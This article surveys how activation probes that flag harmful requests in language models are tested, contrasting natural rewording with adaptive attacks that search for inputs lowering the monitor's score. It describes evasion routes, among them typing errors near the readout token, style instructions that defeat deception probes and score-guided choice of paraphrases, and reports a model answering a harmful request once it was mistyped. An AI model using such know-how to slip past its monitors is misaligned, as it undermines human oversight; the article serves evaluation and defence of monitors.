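# Activation monitors for harmful requests: natural rewording versus optimized obfuscation

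## What the two kinds of test ask of an activation monitor

An activation monitor filters harmful requests using the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a request. It flags the request when those numbers resemble the ones that known harmful requests produce. Most other filters are separate programs that read the request's text. An activation monitor is cheaper to run because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every request with a second language model of similar ability can double the cost of running the service. Their findings informed the monitors that Google has put on its Gemini models.

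Researchers test these monitors in two ways. They can reword harmful requests without changing what each one asks for, then count how many the monitor still flags. Or they can search for inputs that lower the monitor's score while the model still does the harmful thing. Adjusting the model's own weights to the same end also belongs to this second kind of test. Rewording is easier, but a monitor's results on reworded requests don't show how it would perform on the second kind of test.

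### From a request to a score

A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one list of numbers for every token, called an activation and written h. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model from Meta, and 5,120 in two larger models from Alibaba (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

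A token's activation depends on the tokens before it and not on those after it, so only activations from the last word of the request onward can reflect the whole request. A monitor's builder picks a layer and a readout position, which is the token or tokens whose activations the monitor uses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares two positions. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the end of the fixed template text that chat software inserts before the reply, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Other builders average over several tokens. Tsatsos averages over the last eight, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried averaging over every token in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Averaging over a long prompt can dilute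 the signal from a short dangerous passage, so they also tried scoring each token and taking the peak of a running average of the scores.

The probe itself is a small classifier. To build one, a researcher records activations for some hundreds of requests or more, each with a label of harmful or harmless, and fits one weight for every number in h, plus an offset. For a linear probe the score is

s = w·h + b

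where w is the list of weights, b is the offset, and w·h is the sum of each number times its weight. Kramár and colleagues also build probes with more machinery than this, but those too end in a single score. The operator then fixes a threshold τ, and the monitor flags every request with s > τ. What happens next is the operator's choice. In the system that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, a flag sends the exchange on to stronger classifiers.

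Rewording a request changes h to some h′, and the score changes by w·(h′ − h). As Tsatsos points out, movement at right angles to w does not change the score. For example, a toy model might have two numbers per activation, with w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 2.5. A request with h = (3, 1) scores 4. One rewording moves h to (4, 3), which also scores 4. Another moves it half as far, to (2, 1.5), and the score drops to 1.5, below the threshold. So the size of the change in h does not determine whether the monitor will miss the request.

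### Counting hits and false alarms

Two measures are common in this field, and they can give very different results. Suppose a tester has 100 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. Of the harmless requests, 90 score below 0, nine that contain alarming words score 2, and one scores 3. Of the harmful requests, four score 4 and six score 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Each of the four high-scoring harmful requests scores above all 100 harmless ones, which gives 400 pairs, and each of the other six scores above 90, which gives 540. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 940 of the 1,000 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.94, which most people would call good.

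TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of harmful requests that the monitor catches when the threshold flags 1% of the harmless ones. Here, 1% of the harmless requests is one request, so the threshold must be between 2 and 3, say 2.5. The monitor then catches four out of ten harmful requests, or 40%.

If the tester now rewords the harmful requests and the scores of the four high scorers fall from 4 to 1, the AUROC drops only to 0.90, but the TPR at 1% FPR falls from 40% to zero. AUROC changes little because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless requests and uses no threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, stresses that an operator uses a score together with a threshold and bears the consequences of each false alarm. The numbers in this example are invented, but David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found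 a mild version of the same divergence when they added ordinary typing errors to requests.

The weakness of TPR at 1% FPR is that it depends on a few harmless requests with unusually high scores. Gao gives a formula for how many harmless requests a tester needs to set a reliable threshold. To be 95% confident that the monitor will flag at most 1% of new harmless requests, the tester needs 299 independent examples, drawn from the same source as the traffic the monitor will face. Cunningham and colleagues thought the true-positive rate at any single false-alarm rate was too noisy and plain AUROC was unreliable where false alarms are rare. They instead measured the area under the curve between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale to give the low rates more weight.

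### Three kinds of change to an input

David and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which over 40% of real inputs to language models contained typing errors or grammatical noise. People also drop question marks, write in slang and ask the same thing in many ways. These differences are natural surface variation, meaning that nobody chose them with the monitor in mind. A tester can imitate them by writing meaning-preserving rewrites, which are new wordings that make the same request. David and colleagues sensibly treat two versions as the same request if a human reader would take both to express the same intent.

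Other changes are meant to defeat a defence other than the probe, as when someone uses persuasive framing, role-play or another wrapper to get a harmful request past a text filter or the model's refusal. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes partly on prompts of this sort, written by people hired or invited to break a different set of defences. They report that these attackers neither knew of the probes nor had access to them. Such prompts can still lower a probe's score by accident. Mishra and colleagues explain that the score may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, in which case any framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score. These prompts are therefore a harder test than typing errors, but they don't show how the monitor performs against someone trying to evade it.

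The remaining possibility is that someone consults the monitor and keeps what lowers its score. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as adaptive if, while constructing it, the attacker queries some monitor of the relevant family and uses the returned score or decision to generate or select inputs. An attack is non-adaptive if its construction is independent of every such monitor's output. Retrying after a refusal does not count as adaptation, because the refusal comes from the model, not the monitor. An attacker who trains a second probe and uses its scores to select inputs is adapting, even without ever querying the original monitor. When the inputs (or a fine-tuned version of the model) lower the score and the harmful behaviour remains, the result is optimized obfuscation.

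### The same sentence in both tests

Suppose a monitor flags questions about baking, again with a threshold of 2.5. A colleague who has never seen the monitor writes twenty paraphrases of "How do I bake sourdough bread?" Nineteen score above the threshold. The twentieth, "My grandmother made a wonderful sourdough, how would she have gone about it?", scores 0.4.

One tester includes all twenty sentences in the test and reports that the monitor flagged 95% of them. This test is non-adaptive because the tester computed scores but didn't use them to choose the sentences. Another tester scores all twenty, keeps only the grandmother sentence, and reports that the monitor flagged 0%. This test is adaptive. Both reports are correct, and the grandmother sentence is identical in both tests, but only the second tester selected it based on its score.

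How strange a prompt looks doesn't show which kind of test it belongs to. The question in pirate slang looks far odder than the grandmother sentence, but it belongs to a non-adaptive test if the tester chose pirate slang before looking at any score. Older definitions can mislead here because they come mostly from work on images. *A.I. Robustness*, a survey by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random changes that maximize a model's error. This definition combines how a change looks with how someone found it, and only the second part is of much use for text. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) comes closer to that part when it describes adversarial examples as "explicitly and purposefully searched".

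The names that published work gives its tests are also an unreliable guide to which kind of test was run. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which studies probes that detect lying rather than harmful requests, uses the heading "Adversarial Robustness" for a test of eight style shifts, including pirate and sarcastic styles. It used the same eight on models of four sizes, which suggests a fixed list rather than a search against the probe. Kramár and colleagues have a test set named "Adaptive Red Teaming". They describe how a language model rewrote each attack once as a story and a second model checked that the answer was still harmful. Neither step uses a probe score. But they also mention an automated search that improved the prompt for this data set, and whether the set counts as adaptive in the sense used here depends on what that search rewarded.

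Some tests are borderline. Suppose a tester picks typing errors because David and colleagues have shown that such errors lower probe scores, and then applies them without looking at the monitor's scores. The tester has still used scores from a similar monitor to choose the type of change. This is arguably a weak form of adaptation, and the tester should report where the idea came from.

### Two claims that sound alike

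Testers usually run a monitor on reworded requests to support the claim that it responds to more than wording. They search for failures to find out whether it still detects harmful requests when someone is trying to evade it.

An activation contains no information that the text lacks, because the model computes it from the text by a fixed procedure. As Gao shows, a perfect classifier given the text could never do worse than one given only the activation. "More than wording" must therefore mean more than a simple text-only baseline (a classifier that gets the words of the request and no activations) can extract. Stable scores under rewording are only part of the evidence for this, since a classifier that merely counts words can also give stable scores if the rewrites keep the telltale words. Tsatsos accordingly compares probes with text classifiers on harmful and harmless requests that share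 alarming words, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process.

The two claims also differ in how they treat the range of possible rewrites. For the rewriting test, fix a recipe for producing rewrites before anyone looks at a score, and let r be a random rewrite from that recipe. The test estimates

Pr(s(r) > τ)

and a pass means that this probability is high. For the monitor to hold against an opponent, s(r) > τ has to be true of every rewrite the opponent can find that still gets the harmful answer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) drew the same contrast for image classifiers, between average-case performance on "classifier-agnostic" changes and worst-case performance on "classifier-tailored" ones. In the baking example the average was 95%, and the worst case was a miss.

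A linear monitor's score depends on one direction in the activations, w. Passing a test on reworded requests shows that those rewrites did not move activations far enough down that direction to avoid detection, but not that only a change of meaning could. The argument that a pass is also evidence of resistance to an attacker assumes that the score follows what a request asks for. If it does, new words will not lower the score, and changing what is asked defeats the attacker's purpose. Anthropic makes a related argument when it calls internal probes "harder to fool", on the grounds that an attacker can trick a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. Testers hired by the company attacked its system extensively, but they attacked the whole system and not the probe alone.

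Image recognition research also offers an older reason to expect the two kinds of test to be related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argued that researchers studying random corruption and those studying deliberate attacks were working on "essentially the same problem", and found that training against one often helped with the other. But training against attacks also made the classifiers worse on images with fog or altered contrast. There is more direct reason for caution with activation monitors, because attackers have defeated them with inputs optimized for the purpose. Cunningham and colleagues, who are hopeful about probes, warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked.

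Failing a test of natural rewording predicts failure against optimized obfuscation much better than passing predicts success. The 2019 argument is strongest here, because an attacker can exploit the errors a classifier makes on random changes. If plain rewording gets a harmful request past the monitor, and the model still answers it, an attacker can use that rewording too. David and colleagues make this point about the typing errors in their study, which anyone could add on purpose, at no cost and without access to the model.

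## Running a rewrite test: keep the request, change the wording, fix the threshold

A tester should first choose the kinds of variation and write the rewrites, then check that each rewrite still makes the original request, and then fix the probe and its threshold. The tester should compute and compare scores only after these steps, because someone who sees the scores first and then discards rewrites that seem unnatural will be tempted to discard the ones the monitor missed.

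### Choosing and producing the rewrites

The variations in a rewrite test have to match the claim being tested. Adding typing errors is enough to test whether a monitor can handle careless typing, but it doesn't test rewording or translation. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of patching a model's activations, covers a wider range. It turns each harmful prompt into 19 variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, one swap of upper and lower case, and three versions with misspellings or bad grammar. More than half of these are paraphrases, so an average over all 19 would mostly measure the effect of paraphrasing, and it is better to report each kind of variation separately.

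Chat models often refuse to reword a harmful request or distort it when they try, so a test set made from the requests they agree to reword could contain too many mild ones. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, avoided most of this problem by using machine translation, which doesn't produce refusals. They were testing whether five chat models comply with harmful requests, not whether a probe flags them, but their method of producing rewrites suits either purpose. They paraphrased each request by translating it into a language distant from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They kept the first result whose similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88 on a character-matching scale from 0 to 1, to exclude near-copies and rewrites that might have drifted into a different request.

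They also used a Chinese translation, an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question written by a language model. They produced every rewrite once, in advance, and sent the same strings to all five models. As they acknowledge, all but the indirect questions depended on the same translation software, so those rewrites may fail together because of quirks in that software. A tester can check for this dependence by regenerating the rewrites with a different tool. *PatchBench* did so with a second language model and found stable results.

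Harmless requests need rewording too, by the same recipe. If only the harmful requests contained typing errors, a monitor that flagged every typing error would look excellent. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts and found that, depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of them met with a refusal in at least one new wording after getting an answer in the original. (Harmless requests that share a harmful request's vocabulary test something else, and the next section covers them.)

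### Checking that the request survives

Some rewrites no longer contain the harmful request, so a monitor is right not to flag them. Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge whether each rewrite kept the intent of its original. It found the same intent in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations and 94.1% of mixed-language versions, but in only 82.4% of indirect questions, some of which had softened a harmful request into an abstract one. If all the indirect questions that failed this check were harmless, a perfect monitor would ignore them, and a tester who skipped the check would report that it missed 17.6% of harmful requests.

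The judge can be wrong as well. Zhou and colleagues had a person check the judge's labels for refusals and unsafe answers but relied on the judge alone for intent, and they call the 82.4% approximate. It is sensible to read a sample by hand too. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, kept 262 of 285 automatic paraphrases, and a manual check of 50 then found none that changed the meaning. If the 50 were picked at random, that result is still compatible with nearly 6% of paraphrases changing the meaning. A tester can also report results with and without the doubtful rewrites to show whether they affect the findings.

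A request is harmful because of what the person asks for, so a rewrite that asks for the same thing keeps the original's label, even if the model refuses one wording and answers the other. Discarding every pair in which the model's response changed would remove the cases where rewording got a harmful request past the model's refusal, which is when an operator most needs the monitor.

David and colleagues tested whether typing errors change how a model understands a request and how it answers. They took 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts and had three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) answer three versions of each prompt, one clean, one with a few errors and one with every second word mistyped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each noisy prompt's answer with the clean one's, judging 594 pairs and declining the six from one biosecurity prompt. It judged that the model had understood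 the noisy prompt as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, but that the two answers were equivalent in content, depth and the decision to refuse in only 76.6%. For example, Llama refused a clean request for the first step in breaking into the Pentagon. When every second word was mistyped, it gave a similar disclaimer but then described the building's security measures.

These totals combine two different amounts of noise. Based on the counts for each model, intent preservation was 98.7% and response equivalence was 87.5% when the prompt had a few errors. With every second word mistyped, they were 90.6% and 65.7%. Among the 294 pairs from harmful prompts, the decision on whether to refuse changed in 27, and in 15 of those the model moved towards answering.

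The judge in this study inferred intent from the models' answers, so the 94.6% describes how the models interpreted the text. A person might have recognized the same request in some of the other pairs. Comparing the two requests directly, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a better way to decide whether the label still holds. The answers are still worth recording, because if the probe's misses cluster on rewrites that the models no longer refused, that would suggest the probe partly tracks refusal.

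### Freezing the probe and the threshold

By this point the tester should have fixed the layer, the readout position, the probe's weights and the threshold. The tester should set the threshold using harmless requests in their original wording, and should not use those requests for anything else in the test.

Adjusting the threshold after the rewrites are in, to bring false alarms back to 1%, changes what the test measures, as the invented scores from the previous section show. There the threshold was 2.5, the ten highest harmless scores were one 3 and nine 2s, and four harmful requests scored 4. If rewording raises those ten harmless scores by 1 and lowers the four harmful scores by 1, a monitor with the threshold still at 2.5 catches all four harmful requests but flags ten harmless ones instead of one. If the tester raises the threshold to 3.5, false alarms drop back to one, but the monitor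 misses all four harmful requests.

Keeping the threshold fixed shows what an operator would see if people's wording changed and nobody adjusted the monitor. Adjusting the threshold shows how well the scores still separate harmful from harmless requests. A tester who reports the fixed-threshold result needs to include both false alarms and misses, because rewording can increase either.

### Comparing each rewrite with its original

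Comparing each rewrite with the request it came from reveals more than comparing the average miss rates before and after rewording. If a monitor misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests before rewording and 60 afterwards, it may have missed the same 50 plus ten new ones, or it may have caught all of the first 50 and missed 60 new ones. In the second case, the monitor is far more sensitive to wording.

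McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the requests whose outcome changed. For example, when Zhou and colleagues translated harmful requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini began giving unsafe answers to 24 and stopped doing so for two. If translation made no difference, each of these 26 requests would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 95,000. Six of the 20 such tests they ran remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and in most of those six the rewording had made the model safer.

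The other 14 tests are weak evidence that wording made no difference. A typical comparison had only 26 changed outcomes, enough to reliably detect a split of about 78 to 22 or more uneven. Tests of a good monitor will have the same problem, because it misses few requests in either wording, so few outcomes change. Comparing scores helps because it also shows drops that don't change the outcome. For example, a request whose score fell from 6 to 2.6 is still above a threshold of 2.5, but only narrowly.

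Rewrites of the same request are not independent tests, since a request that is hard to detect in one rewrite may be hard to detect in others. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow. Resampling whole groups corrects this. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, includes all the rewrites of each one drawn, recomputes the result, and repeats the process many times. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* did this with 34 families of related prompts.

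A tester also needs to know how much results vary when the wording stays the same. Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts to two of their models five times each, and none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, although the text of the answers usually differed. A probe that reads only the request doesn't depend on a sampled answer, so its scores should vary even less. The tester can easily check this by scoring the originals twice. The tester should keep the result for every request and every rewrite, because the any-miss rate (the share of harmful requests with at least one unflagged rewrite) can't be calculated from averages.

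### What a few typing errors did to one probe

David and colleagues at the security company Zenity ran the most detailed test of this kind on typing errors. They collected 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. Most of the malicious texts are prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model. Only 920 malicious texts (under 2%) come from the two collections of plainly harmful requests, so the study is weaker evidence about monitors for harmful requests than its size suggests.

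Their main probe was linear and used the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on clean text, always testing on a fifth of the data that it had not seen. They then added up to five edits to each test message:

- a period in place of a final question mark
- a neighbouring key struck in the last word
- a neighbouring key struck in an earlier word
- a capital letter just before a punctuation mark, as if the typist had pressed shift too early
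- a final period added or removed

Not every edit applies to every message, and the average was about 3.3 edits.

AUROC fell from 0.9980 to 0.9925. The drop looks small because AUROC is so close to its maximum of 1, but it means the chance that a harmless text outscores a malicious one nearly quadrupled, from 0.20% to 0.75%. TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of malicious texts missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. At a looser threshold that allows 5% false alarms, misses rose from 0.5% to 3.3%.

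David and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each condition to hold false alarms at 1%. Keeping one threshold throughout might have produced fewer extra misses but more false alarms, because the errors also raised the scores of some harmless texts. In paired comparisons, the median malicious text's score hardly changed, but the worst-affected 5% lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why an error near the end does the most damage

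An error has its largest effect on the activation of the token it alters. David and colleagues found that a single mistyped letter rotated that token's activation by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, and left its length about the same. For comparison, the last-token activations of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average in Llama.

If an activation of length R turns through an angle θ, it moves a distance of

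2R sin(θ/2)

and a linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of w. A turn of 45° moves the activation by 0.77R and a turn of 5° by 0.09R, so the most that the score can change is about nine times smaller in the second case.

The turn shrinks to below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Those later tokens draw on all the text before them, most of which is unchanged. In Llama, a mistyped letter ten tokens before the end turned the last token's activation by only 4.7°. Changing the final question mark, right next to the last token, turned that activation by 7.9° when the replacement was a period and by 26.4° when it was a slash. The sharp turn and quick decay appeared in all three models.

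Several of the edits in the bundle fall at the end of the message, where the probe takes its reading. David and colleagues chose the edits partly by these measurements of how far activations turned, but left out the slash because it was unusually disruptive. They didn't use the probe's scores to select edits, so the test is non-adaptive. It is also a stress test, and they don't claim that any real group of users types this way.

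### Reading from more than one token

If the problem is that one badly placed error can spoil a single reading, reading more tokens should help. David and colleagues compared five probes on the bundle and on another kind of noise, in which they mistyped every second word. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | Every second word mistyped |
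|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, strongest tokens from the whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The last-token probe lost more from three or four errors than from errors in half the words, which makes sense if the position of the errors matters more than their number. Replacing the probe with a small neural network at the same token didn't help (the loss was 12.5 points), so a more powerful classifier could not make up for reading at a poorly chosen token.

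Averaging over the whole message nearly eliminated the loss from the bundle, because a few spoiled tokens barely change an average of mostly good ones. It did worst when errors were spread throughout the message, since a plain average includes every spoiled token. The attention and MultiMax probes, which can weight some tokens more than others, held up best across both kinds of noise. A tester who tried only the bundle would have ranked the averaging network first.

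### Repairing the probe

One repair is to switch to an attention or MultiMax probe, but this requires replacing the deployed monitor. David and colleagues also tried two repairs that keep a linear probe at a single token.

The simpler of the two is to train on noisy text. The new probe was trained on texts with random combinations of end-of-message errors, then tested on the full bundle. It caught 97.5% of malicious texts without errors and 93.8% with them, a remaining loss of 3.7 points. Only one of the bundle's five edits, the mistyped letter in an earlier word, was absent from training, so this isn't quite a test on unfamiliar noise.

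The other repair uses the quick decay. After the user's message, the system inserts a fixed passage of about 30 tokens, and the probe reads the end of that passage, well away from any typing error. The system then discards the passage and generates the reply from the computation it had already stored for the user's message, so the reply is unaffected. A probe trained at this new position caught 99.3% of malicious texts without typing errors and 98.7% of those with them. The passage added less than 4 milliseconds when the system handled one request at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

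These figures come from a probe trained on other examples from the same 29 datasets. David and colleagues also trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one, which is closer to using a monitor on a new kind of traffic. Seven of the datasets contained both harmless and malicious texts. On these, the original last-token probe caught an average of 38.9% of malicious texts at 1% FPR without typing errors, and the bundle lowered that by 3.5 points. Adding the fixed passage raised the rate without typing errors to 47.2%, but the bundle then reduced it by 4.5 points. The passage therefore improved detection on unfamiliar data but did not make the probe more resistant to typing errors there.

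The small average loss is partly misleading, because a probe that already misses nearly everything in a dataset can't drop much further. In the two datasets where the original probe still worked well, the bundle lowered its score by 11.2 and 8.1 points. Still, the move to unfamiliar data hurt the probe far more than the typing errors did, and a tester who rewords only requests from the probe's training sources won't see that effect. When David and colleagues held out each of the two plain collections in turn, the probe at its default threshold recognized 96% of the harmful requests in one and 43% in the other.

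All the probe results come from one layer of one model. Activations in the other two models moved in the same way, but nobody trained probes on them in this study. David and colleagues also tested the repairs only against noise they had fixed in advance. Someone searching for text that lowers the score at the end of the inserted passage might find some, and the 0.6-point loss doesn't show how hard that would be.

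### Changing the style instead of the spelling

Typing errors leave the words recognizable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on a larger change, the eight fixed styles mentioned earlier. It told models from Google's Gemma 3 family either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers on purpose, and trained linear probes to distinguish the two using the last token of the answer. It then added an instruction to answer in a particular style, such as that of a pirate, a small child or a formal academic.

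In neutral style, AUROC was at least 0.99 for all four model sizes. Averaged over the eight styles, it fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion. Guessing would score 0.5. The study suggests that the probes had learned incidental differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models follow style instructions well enough to erase them.

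The 27-billion model's result was much less severe in a later experiment, where the probe read layer 34 instead of layer 27. On four of the styles (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic), the average AUROC was 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34, with no stylistic variety in the training data either time. Training on the other four styles then raised it to 0.983. The study attributes the larger model's fragility entirely to narrow training data, but most of the improvement came with the change of layer. This is a good reason to freeze the layer before a test, and to try more than one while developing the probe.

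The study also differs from a rewrite test because the style instruction changed the model's answer but left the question unchanged, so there was no reworded request whose intent a judge could check. In addition, 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive were actually correct. In the two model sizes where the study checked, the probe identified these just as accurately as real falsehoods, so it seems to detect that someone told the model to lie.

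*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded 106 questions, though its probes also concern honesty. It used three grades of rewording: swapping individual words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. AUROC fell from above 0.999 on the original kind of question to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and grade. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping words gave 0.587 and back-translation gave 0.579. A few synonyms would be unlikely to do as much damage as a complete rewording, so something other than wording may be contributing. Scoring the same 106 questions in their original form would test this, since a probe that also failed on those would be failing because the questions were new, not because they were reworded.

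### Using rewrites as training data

Rewrites that expose a weakness can also help repair it, as long as the tester holds some kinds back for the final test. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, used rewrites to train a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. They prompted a language model to write three versions of each instruction in each of seven styles, including polite prose, a numbered checklist and a code comment, while keeping the original goal. They changed only the instruction in each document, and discarded duplicates and malformed answers. They generated the whole set once, without consulting the detector.

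Liu and colleagues then varied how much weight the rewrites had in training and tested the detector against attacks that did adapt to it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the original detector. The rate fell to 3.8% when rewrites had 1% of the training weight and to zero when they had 5%. Training on non-adaptive rewrites therefore gave some protection against adaptive attacks. Passing a test on such rewrites could not have shown this.

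The protection made the agent complete fewer tasks, because the detector also began removing harmless sentences. With no attack under way, the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks with the original detector, 50.5% at the 1% weight and 41.7% at the 5% weight. On a harder benchmark with longer tasks, the 5% weight reduced completion from 36.7% to 3.3%. The detector works from a separate program's numerical summary of the text, not from the activations of the model it protects, so an activation monitor might gain more or less from the same training.

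## Checking whether the monitor reads more than topic and vocabulary

A monitor that only counts words can pass a rewrite test if the rewrites keep the telltale words. A monitor that reacts only to the topic can also pass, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the topic. For example, a monitor that flagged every mention of explosives, in any wording or language, would catch every rewrite of a request for help building a bomb, but it would also flag a question about how airports detect bombs.

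A tester can use two controls to check whether a monitor reads more than topic and vocabulary. Running a text-only baseline on the same rewrites shows whether word statistics are enough to pass. Adding harmless requests on the same topics shows whether the monitor passes merely by flagging the topic. The test needs both controls because a topic detector can easily outperform a word counter. It recognizes synonyms that weren't in the word counter's training data, but it still flags harmless requests on the same topic.

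### Building a text-only baseline

The usual baseline is deliberately simple. Tsatsos turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and gives less weight to words that appear in most prompts (TF-IDF weighting). A classifier of the same type as the probe then learns one weight per word. Tsatsos also tries pairs of neighbouring words, strings of three to five characters, and prompt length alone; the character strings worked best. Whatever its inputs, the baseline should be trained on the same requests as the probe, have its threshold set by the same rule, and be tested on the same rewrites. Otherwise, a gap between the two may only reflect differences in training or testing.

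Besides words, the cues to rule out include text length and position in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for prompt injections in what an AI agent reads. They trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Without using any words or activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

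Similar results are common for harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, paired collections of harmful prompts with collections of ordinary ones, trained a probe on 80% of the prompts in each pair and tested it on the rest. The probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was 84% to 100% accurate, and more than 95% accurate for most pairs.

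Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes also rely on surface patterns. That doesn't quite follow, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways, but a test on these datasets can't distinguish a good probe from a word counter. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports the same problem with toxicity and jailbreak datasets, where word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. For classifying text as positive or negative, word counts gave only 0.83 and an activation-based method gave 0.97, because phrases like "not bad" mean something that neither word means alone.

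Comparing activation probes with text-only classifiers is only useful on prompts whose words don't give away the label. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and always tested on a group of prompts whose alarming words had not appeared in training. The probes on four base models had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. This is decent evidence that activations provide information that word counts don't.

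The probes' advantage over the character-count baseline was less reliable on other prompts. Tsatsos applied the same probes to prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that chat models often refuse without good reason, mixed with some ordinary instructions. The baseline scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so the weakest probe was only slightly better. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

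### Harmless text in harmful phrasing

Wang and colleagues also had the chat model GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with something benign while keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless prompts without changing their meaning.

One of their Llama-3.1-8B probes was trained on AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. It classified 99.5% of the original prompts correctly. The cleaned prompts were all supposed to be harmless, but the probe flagged 79.4% of them (20.6% accuracy). It flagged 4.0% of the paraphrases of the cleaned prompts (96.0% accuracy).

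| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 99.5% accuracy | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged |

Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless text, so they measured false alarms and not missed harm. Their probe evidently relied heavily on phrasing, and a reasonable guess is that it would miss some harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing. Only a rewrite test on harmful requests can show whether it does.

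The false alarms occurred across three models, four collections of harmful prompts and two of ordinary ones. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts and 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

The cleaned prompts may not all be natural. The instructions asked GPT-4o for benign words that look or sound like the harmful ones, such as "book" for "bomb", so presumably nobody would write some of the resulting sentences. A tester borrowing this control would do better with harmless requests that a person might really make.

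Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B recognized 99.8% of the AdvBench requests and 99.5% of those in HarmBench, another standard collection, as harmful, and it judged all the ordinary instructions harmless. The model could therefore distinguish these collections well, and the probes' errors came from what they had learned from its activations. This test used the original prompts, so it doesn't show that the model would have judged the cleaned ones harmless.

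### Leaving out a whole dataset

A probe can also learn to recognize where a prompt came from. If every example from one collection is harmful and every example from another is harmless, then anything that distinguishes the two collections will also predict the label. It might be the subject matter, the typical length or the punctuation. (Llorente-Saguer, in a study that a later section covers, had to remove a punctuation cue that separated two datasets.)

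The probes in *False Sense of Security* did very badly on datasets they were not trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval correctly classified 99.5% of new prompts from those datasets, but detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTailsEval in training, detection fell to 15.2% on AdvBench and 7.5% on HarmBench.

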